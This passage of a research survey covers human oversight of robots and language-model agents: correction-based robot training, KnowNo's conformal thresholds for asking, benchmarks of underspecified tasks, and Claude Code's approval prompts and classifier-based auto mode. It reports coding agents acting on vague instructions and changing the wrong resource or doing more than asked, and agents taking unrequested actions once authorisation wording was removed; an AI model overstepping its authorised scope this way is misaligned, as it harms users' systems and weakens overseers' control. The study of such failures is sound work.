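The tasks ranged from assembling a shelf and a car dashboard to whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. For most tasks, Luo and colleagues trained a comparison robot with HG-DAgger on the same number of practice runs and a comparable number of interventions. People couldn't usefully correct the robot during the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, so the comparison robots copied 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for pan-flipping.

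| Task | Training time | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 100% | 79% |
| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 100% | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt over pulleys | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 100% | 8% |
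| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |

Across all the tasks, robots trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials. A robot that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional mistakes.

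On the tasks Luo and colleagues plotted, the share of steps under human control fell during training and reached 0% by the end. People took over for long stretches early on, but later they only had to fix small errors. With HG-DAgger, people had to keep stepping in, and the total time they spent in control didn't reliably fall.

The robot needed corrections for some tasks but not others. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed at all three tasks the researchers tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard, and always at flipping the object. The first two tasks require constant adjustment as the parts touch, so demonstrations can't cover every error, whereas the flip is closer to a single practised movement.

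The robots also learned to recover from problems. When someone forced a gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot picked the part up again and continued. Luo and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the robot's own exploration, which would not have been possible if a person had prevented every mistake.

Training all 12 separate skills took just under 24 hours, with a person available to intervene for most of it. That averages less than two hours per skill, compared with 4.5 hours of watching for one Atari game. But the robots worked at fixed stations with small variations. For instance, the memory card's starting position varied by 4 cm and 6 degrees. Luo and colleagues didn't test the robots in unstructured surroundings, and every new task requires training from scratch.

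A 0% intervention rate is also weak evidence of safety by itself. People intervened when a robot was stuck as well as when it was about to do damage, and the main measures (success, speed and intervention rate) did not include a count of dangerous moves. Once the person leaves, the robot has no equivalent of the Atari Blocker to check its actions, although the controller's limits still apply.

Later systems apply human corrections to larger models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a model that turns images and instructions into movements away from poor motions, and RaC, which learns from corrections how to recover during long tasks. It criticizes such methods for making the robot learn a whole task at once instead of dividing it into stages. *ReF-HIL* (2026) aims to get more from each correction by shaping the robot's estimates of an action's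 value around the actions the person chose. Its training still begins with 20 demonstrations for each task and continues with a person at the SpaceMouse.

### When an instruction fits several actions

In HIL-SERL the goal is fixed and the person helps the robot reach it. A kitchen robot that takes spoken requests may be able to carry out every movement but not know which one the user wants. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

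KnowNo uses a language model as its planner. The model receives the request and a description of the scene, and proposes four different actions. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the choices and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which choice is correct and records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set how confident a language model must be for the robot to act without asking the user. A fixed cutoff, such as asking whenever the highest probability falls below 85%, would be simpler, but language models can be confidently wrong, so an 85% probability doesn't mean that the model is right 85% of the time. KnowNo fixes the error rate and lets the number of questions vary, whereas in ThriftyDAgger the robot may call for help only at a fixed rate and the error rate can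 vary.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the user accepts an error rate of 15%. Conformal prediction then works as follows:

1. People collect 400 calibration examples, which are scenes and requests like those the robot will meet, and mark the correct action in each.
2. For each example, the system calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. If the model gave it 0.7, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model was surprised by the right answer.
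3. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341.
4. If the 341st score is 0.90, the cut-off is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. For each new request, the system keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.10.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

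The cut-off of 0.10 is invented, as are the probabilities in this table, but they show what can happen.

| Request | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Actions kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.95 | 0.02 | Plastic | Acts correctly |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.60 | 0.33 | Both | Asks |
| The same request, with an overconfident model | 0.04 | 0.93 | Metal | Acts wrongly without asking |

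The method can limit how often the last case occurs, but can't prevent it entirely. If the new request comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. The chance that it ranks in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the actions the system keeps include the correct one. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A worse model gives the correct action less probability, which lowers the cut-off and makes the system ask more questions.

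A lower error rate has the same effect. The system uses the 381st score at 5% and the 397th at 1%. Each step up the list lowers the cut-off or leaves it unchanged, so more actions pass and the robot asks more often.

The 85% figure is an average over all possible sets of 400 examples, and an unlucky set could make the cut-off too high. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly, so that the set they draw has a 99% chance of delivering at least 85%. With 400 examples, they use roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st.

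If a robot has an 85% chance of getting each step right and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step task correctly only 44% of the time. To make the 85% apply to the whole task, KnowNo gives each calibration task a single score, based on the step where the model assigned the lowest confidence to the correct action.

### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, and set the permitted error rate at 15%. The robot asked for help with 18% of requests that used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked for help with 69% of requests that were vague about position, such as "next to", and 79% of those vague about number, such as "a few blocks".

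The real-robot tests compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which keeps adding the most probable actions until their total probability passes a chosen level. Simple Set was tuned to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did in simulation, so that the remaining difference would be in the number of questions. In the sorting test, a robot arm had to separate toy foods that a simulated user liked from those the user disliked, given only some of the user's preferences. In the kitchen test, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away objects.

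| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps or requests with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 25% error allowed | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 15% error allowed | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked fewer questions than Simple Set for the same number of right plans. In the kitchen, it asked 67 questions per 100 requests and produced 25 more right plans than never asking, or about 2.7 questions for each additional right plan. In the sorting test, the robot needed help at some point in 92% of the tasks. The researchers made many of the requests ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in everyday use might ask fewer questions.

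With a different language model, GPT-3.5, the planner still reached 87% in the kitchen scenarios but asked for help with 86% of requests. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content.

Labelling 400 calibration examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. The person then has to keep answering questions for as long as the robot is in use, because their answers don't change the cut-off. HIL-SERL takes a similar amount of time at first, but the robot no longer needs corrections once it has mastered the task.

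### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the robot's plans and assumes that the description of the scene is accurate, that the robot can physically carry out the action, and that the user answers questions correctly. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the calibration doesn't cover problems with seeing and handling objects.

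KnowNo's guarantee also counts all errors equally, so putting a drink in the wrong drawer matters as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The kitchen test used seven equally likely types of request, and requests of one type had a potentially unsafe interpretation. A robot that got every request of that type wrong and all the others right would fail 14.3% of the time and still meet its 85% target. The guarantee allows this, though nothing suggests that KnowNo behaved this way.

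An overseer who wanted a separate limit on dangerous errors could calibrate on dangerous requests alone. With a permitted error rate of 1%, this would take at least 99 examples, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list. Someone would have to think of those situations in advance or wait for them to happen, as the Atari overseers waited for their agents to attempt catastrophes.

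### Why a new setting weakens it

The argument about positions in the list works only if new requests resemble the calibration examples. Suppose that 80% of the calibration requests are clear and 20% are vague, and that with the chosen cut-off the robot discards the correct action for 5% of the clear requests and 55% of the vague ones. Its overall error rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%.

In another household, 20% of the requests might be clear and 80% vague. The same robot with the same cut-off would then have an error rate of

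0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 55% = 45%.

The robot gets no warning of the change, because it doesn't learn which of the decisions it made without asking were wrong unless someone tells it. New objects can cause the same problem. If the calibration kitchen had no metal bowls, the examples don't show how confident the model is when it makes a mistake with one.

KnowNo needs someone to supply calibration examples that represent the place where the robot will work, but unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, it doesn't have to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the examples in the user's home, with the user telling the robot what they meant by each request.

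## Language-model agents given incomplete instructions

KnowNo's robot chose from a handful of actions, and the user could clear up the ambiguity by naming a bowl. A language-model agent that writes a report or repairs software may lack a detail that affects dozens of later actions, and nobody gives it a list of possible interpretations. In 2026 several research groups studied underspecified tasks, which omit something the agent needs in order to do what the person wants. They took tasks that agents could already do, removed part of the instructions and recorded how the agents responded.

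### How researchers make the gaps

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 such tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents call outside tools to answer a request; SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair real software; and TheAgentCompany, where they do office work for a simulated software company. The researchers kept only tasks on which agents had done reasonably well with full instructions, so that the missing information would be the likely cause of later failures.

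A language model splits each set of instructions into pieces and sorts them into four kinds:

- Goal: what the agent should produce, such as a summary of a certain length for a certain reader.
- Constraint: the rules and thresholds, such as the budget for a flight.
- Input: which file, database or tool to use.
- Context: background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

The model also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, for how badly the task would fail without it and for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is

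criticality × (1 − guessability).

An essential threshold that nobody could guess scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and an equally essential file name that an agent might work out scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from each of the 285 tasks. They also tried replacing a piece with vague words such as "the file". Vague wording could be harder for agents because they often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion sometimes left an obvious gap.

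A model's judgment of what matters may be wrong, so Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each shortened task several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill it in.

They also discarded shortened tasks that had turned into different but complete requests. For example, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can carry out without any sign that something is missing. This filter makes sense in a test of whether agents ask for missing information, but many requests that are missing a prohibition also look complete, such as "delete the old logs" when the full instruction was "delete the old logs except those from March".

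### How much asking restored

A second language model played the user. It knew the missing pieces, answered questions about them and told the agent to use its best judgement on anything else. Each agent had three attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded. These are the results for the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks:

| Model | Passed with full instructions | Passed with a gap | Passed with a gap and a user to ask | Runs with a question | Questions per run that had any | Points gained per question |
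|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions the model asked. Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. (At 1.11 questions per run, 186 questions would come from about 56% of its 300 runs, so the reported 73% may be too high.) GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked far more questions.

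The size of the fall partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, since half of the 100 gaps had already made every attempt fail in the trials. The recovery is more informative. None of the five models returned to its original score, even though the simulated user would have supplied everything that was missing. The most common fault the researchers found in the questions was poor wording, mainly several questions combined into one.

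Asking questions helped less elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12% and rose from 69% to 73%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked and stayed at about 73%. In the simulated company, each of the five models passed between 29% and 34% of the incomplete tasks, and asking added 4 to 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question there, 0.24 points, because it asked in only 18% of runs. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% and gained 0.04 points per question.

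Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would ask fewer questions if it knew they were burdensome. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the MCP-Atlas tasks with a note about the user and measured partial progress instead of full success.

| What the note told the agent | Questions | Progress gained by asking | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| The user is sitting with you, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
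| The user is busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

The agent asked less than half as many questions under the strictest note as it did with an attentive user. The 142 extra questions it asked the attentive user brought 8.9 more points, or about 0.06 each, so under the strictest note the agent dropped its less useful questions first, but also some that it needed. The experiment covers only one model, and the downside of asking existed only in the wording of the note.

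*CLEAT* (October 2026) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions and tests it on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

*AM-Bench* (2026), also from October, compares models in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. It counts only explicit requests to the user, so an agent that expresses doubt only in its private reasoning gets no credit. To estimate the benefit of asking, the benchmark replaces the result of any run in which the agent asks a question with the average from three runs with full instructions. This assumes that asking a question recovers all the missing information, which seems optimistic given how far the models in *LHAW* stayed below their original scores.

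### Asking the question that narrows the possibilities most

An agent could choose its questions by how much it expects to learn from the answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, start from a standard measure of this. Let G be the user's real goal, x everything the agent has seen so far, Q a question and A the answer. The expected information gain is

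I(G; A | Q, x) = E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)],

where E is the average over possible answers. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is.

Suppose a user wants to change a flight and has four bookings that seem equally likely to be the one they mean. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the flights are in June, asking whether the user means a June flight reduces the entropy to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. Asking for the booking number identifies the flight and gains 2 bits. Asking "Are you sure?" gains nothing, because the user would answer yes in every case.

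An agent can't list every goal a person might have, so Deng and colleagues approximate the gain during training, when they know the real goal. They reward a small language model, the clarifier, with

R = (1/L) × [ln P(G | x, Q, A) − ln P(G | x)],

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a written description of the goal and L is the length of the description in tokens (words or parts of words). If an answer makes a 20-token description 100 times more probable, the reward is ln 100 / 20 = 0.23. Staying silent earns zero. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to a specific question, since otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards with generic ones.

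They trained the clarifier on 500 customer-service conversations for a shop, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Clarifying turns per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained to write questions that another model rates highly | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 | 29.6 |
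| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 25.1 |

The last clarifier did best and asked the fewest questions, but the improvement was about two more shop tasks and one or two more airline tasks. Across five agents, the average improvement was 3.7%, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

The clarifier considers asking a question only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That is early enough if the tool was a search, but too late if it cancelled the wrong booking. Information gain also doesn't measure the harm a wrong guess could do. If an agent is 99% sure which of two databases the user means, asking can gain at most 0.08 bits, whether the other database holds test data or the records of every customer.

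### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent that reports low confidence may be facing a hard choice between similar products, or it may have a request such as "find me a shirt" with no size or colour. Only the second problem calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore asks the model for two numbers at every step: its confidence c that the next action will help, and its uncertainty u about whether the request is complete. Both run from 0 to 1. The agent asks the user if

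u ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold the designer sets. Otherwise it acts, and it keeps both numbers in its history so that it can refer to them later.

Matsnev adapted two benchmarks, one for online shopping and one for household tasks, so that half of the tasks were underspecified. The score, F1, combines precision and recall as Trinh and colleagues' Ask-F1 does, but it counts tasks instead of single questions. Precision is how often the task was underspecified when the agent asked a question, and recall is how often the agent asked when the task was underspecified. An agent that asks in every task has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

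On the household tasks, separating the two kinds of doubt raised F1 by 73% over a method with a single confidence number, averaged across five models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2. F1 was also 36% higher than with a version that also remembered its past confidence. These gains are relative, so a 73% improvement would raise a score of 0.40 to 0.69. Separating the two kinds of doubt gave the highest F1 with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

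This method works through an ordinary prompt and needs no labelled examples, whereas KnowNo needed hundreds to set its cut-off. But it has no guaranteed error rate, and it relies on models to report their own doubt, which they tend to understate. An agent that wrongly believed a folder of photographs was empty could be sure of both the request and the action.

### When an answer arrives too late

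The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × [1 − C(t)].

V(t) is the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If an answer would have been worth 40 points at the start and 60% of the actions so far have depended on that information, the answer is now worth at most 16 points, assuming those actions cannot be undone.

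To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 of the LHAW tasks and prevented the agent from asking questions. A user message supplied the missing information at a fixed point, such as after 10% or 50% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. They ran four models more than 6,000 times in total. The figures below are the shares of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts.

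| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

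On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through the task added 38 points, but learning it at 30% added only 10. On a short task, an agent that has already chosen the wrong tools has little chance to recover. The benefit of supplying missing inputs fell more slowly, perhaps because the agent could find some of them by exploring.

On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer at the 90% point helped with all three kinds of gap in the table, which contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The samples are small, with only 18 pairs of task and model in the first row. Some agents did better with a late answer than with full instructions, probably by chance.

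In 300 further sessions in the simulated company, agents could decide for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet completed 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, so success depends on more than the number and timing of questions. Gulati and colleagues recommend checking the goal within the first few actions and supplying constraints before the agent starts.

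### The cost of a person's attention

Someone must be available to answer each question an agent asks. Human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and model usage another 20 to 25%, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. At those shares, halving the price of the model would cut variable costs by 10 to 12.5%, while halving oversight would cut them by 35 to 37.5%. The shares exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and staff to maintain the agent, and McKinsey doesn't give the sample or method behind them. It also says the split is different for tasks that use the model heavily, such as writing code.

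People also lose time when an agent asks no questions. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), a different team from LHAW's, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work in case it made a mistake, and one of them had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But many found the record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work, which broke up their attention.

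The researchers then built a side panel that points out decisions the agent is making on its own. In a test with 16 people, the panel helped them notice things they had left out of their instructions. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the task.

### Search, work or ask

Someone who runs several agents may have several questions waiting at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with agents that each handle a purchase for the same manager. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period an agent can do one of two things:

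- It can search old records for the requirement, which costs something and may fail.
- It can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the requirement, such as comparing prices.

The agent can also submit a question and continue searching or working while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds before the manager answers, the agent withdraws its question.

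Let p be the chance that the records contain the requirement, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p α (1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p (1 − α)ᵏ].

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.8, this gives

- first search: 0.3 × 0.8 / 1 = 24%
- after one failure: 0.048 / 0.76 = 6.3%
- after two failures: 0.0096 / 0.712 = 1.3%

The chance falls quickly because each failure makes it more likely that the requirement isn't in the records at all.

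Suppose an agent has finished its other work and submitted its question, but the manager is away. Another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where η is the cost of the manager's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. With η = 0.5, w = 1 and a = 0.25, a successful search saves 4.5. The first search is then worth 1.08 on average, the second 0.28 and the third 0.06. If a search costs 0.1, the agent should search twice. If it costs 1.5, the agent should just wait.

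An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the records have a 50% chance of containing the requirement, one search shows whether they do, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the manager has to answer in 50% of cases. An agent with one period of work left should ask at once. Half the time, the manager answers while the agent works. Otherwise the agent searches, and half of those searches fail, so the manager answers in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases. The second agent takes more of the manager's time, but it would finish later on average if it searched first. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

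### Why the agents can't be ranked one by one

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on the task itself always gives a manager the best order for answering waiting questions. Such a score might combine a question's urgency with the agent's chance of finding the answer itself, and the manager would start with the highest-scoring question.

In their example, the manager is always available and none of the agents has other work. Each period of delay costs 4 for Task A, 1 for Task B and 0.5 for Task C. One search by the agent has a 75% chance of finding the requirement for Task A and a 10% chance for Task B. Searching can't find the requirement for Task C, so only the manager can help. The table gives the expected total cost.

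| Manager answers first | A and B waiting | A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only tasks A and B, the manager should answer A first because delaying it does a lot of harm. Adding task C reverses that order, even though A and B have not changed. If the manager still answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will need an answer. It is better to answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed in the meantime and leave the manager free to answer C.

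The best plan for a whole group takes too long to compute once there are more than a few tasks. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly. The price of sharing the manager between tasks i and j is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ,

where Vᵢⱼ is the lowest expected cost when the two tasks share a manager, and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are their costs when each has its own. For example, if two tasks can only wait for a manager who is available half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, the cheaper one goes second and waits two extra periods. The price is 2. PCP adds up the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs to estimate what the future will cost, then picks the cheapest next step.

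Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was at most 1.87% above it. On average, this was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than having each agent search once before asking.

Most of this saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task, rather than from coordination across tasks. A policy that does this but ignores the other tasks had a cost only about 1% higher than PCP's. Coordination matters more in larger groups. With 48 tasks, PCP's cost was 12% lower than that policy's. PCP needs estimates of p, α and a. In tests with wrong estimates, its cost rose to as much as 10% above the lowest possible.

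### The case study with real agents

The researchers also had language-model agents make purchases, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to pick the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit that its instructions didn't state. A search returned six documents, including outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. The agents made no mistakes in 640 supplier choices, and they always recognised whether a search had found the right document.

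When the manager was rarely available and searches had a high cost, PCP's cost was 11% lower than that of the policy that ignored other tasks. By the calculation above, an agent on its own should never search in this setting, but under PCP the four agents made 3.6 searches between them, because each successful search freed the manager to help another agent. When the manager was always available and searches had a high cost, the two policies had identical costs.

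The 11% comes from only ten groups of purchases, with a standard deviation of 27%. The manager was a script that always gave the right answer. The policy chose whether each agent searched, worked or submitted its question, so the agents didn't decide when to ask. They also had no way to act on a guess, so the study can't show whether better coordination would prevent harmful guesses.

### Studies that measure harm

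Most of these studies measure task success, not harm, so an agent that gives up gets the same failing score as one that deletes the wrong folder. When one success in three attempts counts as a pass, damage done in the other two doesn't change the score.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, do measure harm. They wrote 69 tasks in which a coding agent maintains software or the systems that run it, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or tool. They then varied three things in the instructions:

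- how clearly the user states the action, in four steps
- how precisely the user identifies its target, in four steps from a full name to "the old one"
- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread

Each task has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, for 2,208 in all. The right action is the same in every version. After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary.

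| Harness and model | Did only the right thing | Crossed a boundary | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The abstract reports a higher rate of crossed boundaries, 55.8 to 67.8%, but includes only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost always acted, so it did the right thing most often and also crossed the most boundaries. It would have ranked first if the test had counted only completed tasks.

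Agents made the most mistakes when the instructions left out the target. When the instructions named the target in full, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were entirely correct, and 9.6% changed the wrong thing. With the vaguest description of the target, 8.6% were correct and 75.1% changed the wrong thing. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

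The possible damage made almost no difference to how often the agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is missing, such as which branch the user means, but not when a dangerous action has a plausible target.

Asking more questions didn't always reduce harm. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, possibly because the Codex harness makes asking easier. It crossed boundaries about equally often in both, and did the right thing less often in Codex. Many of the extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions rather than harmful ones.

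The agents ran without confirmation from a person, on simplified copies of real systems, and two of the three models were small, cheap ones, so the rates don't predict how often a stronger or supervised agent would cause damage. But comparing versions of the same task isolates the effect of the wording, and the result agrees with the earlier finding that Claude Code took unrequested actions only after researchers removed the statement of what it was authorised to do. Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact resource they want changed, which takes a few extra words and removes the uncertainty that agents handled worst.

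## Approval prompts in coding agents

Nobody approved the agents' actions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. A user who read each command before it ran might have noticed that the agent was about to delete the wrong branch. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked the user to approve commands before running them, unless the user changed its settings. Anthropic then made a second model the default reviewer, because its data suggested that people had stopped reading what they approved.

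### Four ways to run Claude Code

In Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent will soon be waiting for an answer.

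A user can also put the agent in a sandbox, or switch approval off altogether, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. The fourth option, auto mode, came out in March 2026. In this mode, a separate model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

| Arrangement | What holds the agent back | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user's answer to each prompt | Read and answer every prompt |
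| Sandbox | Fixed limits on files and network access | Configure access for each new capability |
| Approval off | Only the agent's own judgement | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |
| Auto mode | A classifier that can block actions | Step in when the classifier keeps blocking the agent |

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that since version 2.1.283 interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, or in Manual mode where auto mode isn't available. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or switch approval off, so people who download a project don't inherit its author's choice. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

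### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users look more closely at plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts, and they rejected 39% of them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. But users also took steps to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off, and 62% of users had either switched it off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad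 enough to allow almost any command.

People may read plans more closely because a plan concerns decisions they expect to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A permission prompt usually shows a shell command, which is a decision about how to do the work, and many users wouldn't know what the right command looks like. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is good evidence that people read plans but doesn't show how often they would notice a harmful one.

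The number of actions also makes it hard to approve each one carefully. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four messages. Users the model rated as experts at their task got about 12 actions from each message, while novices got five. The rating depended partly on how precisely people worded their directions, so the users who gave the agent the best context also had the most actions to check.

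### From approving to interrupting

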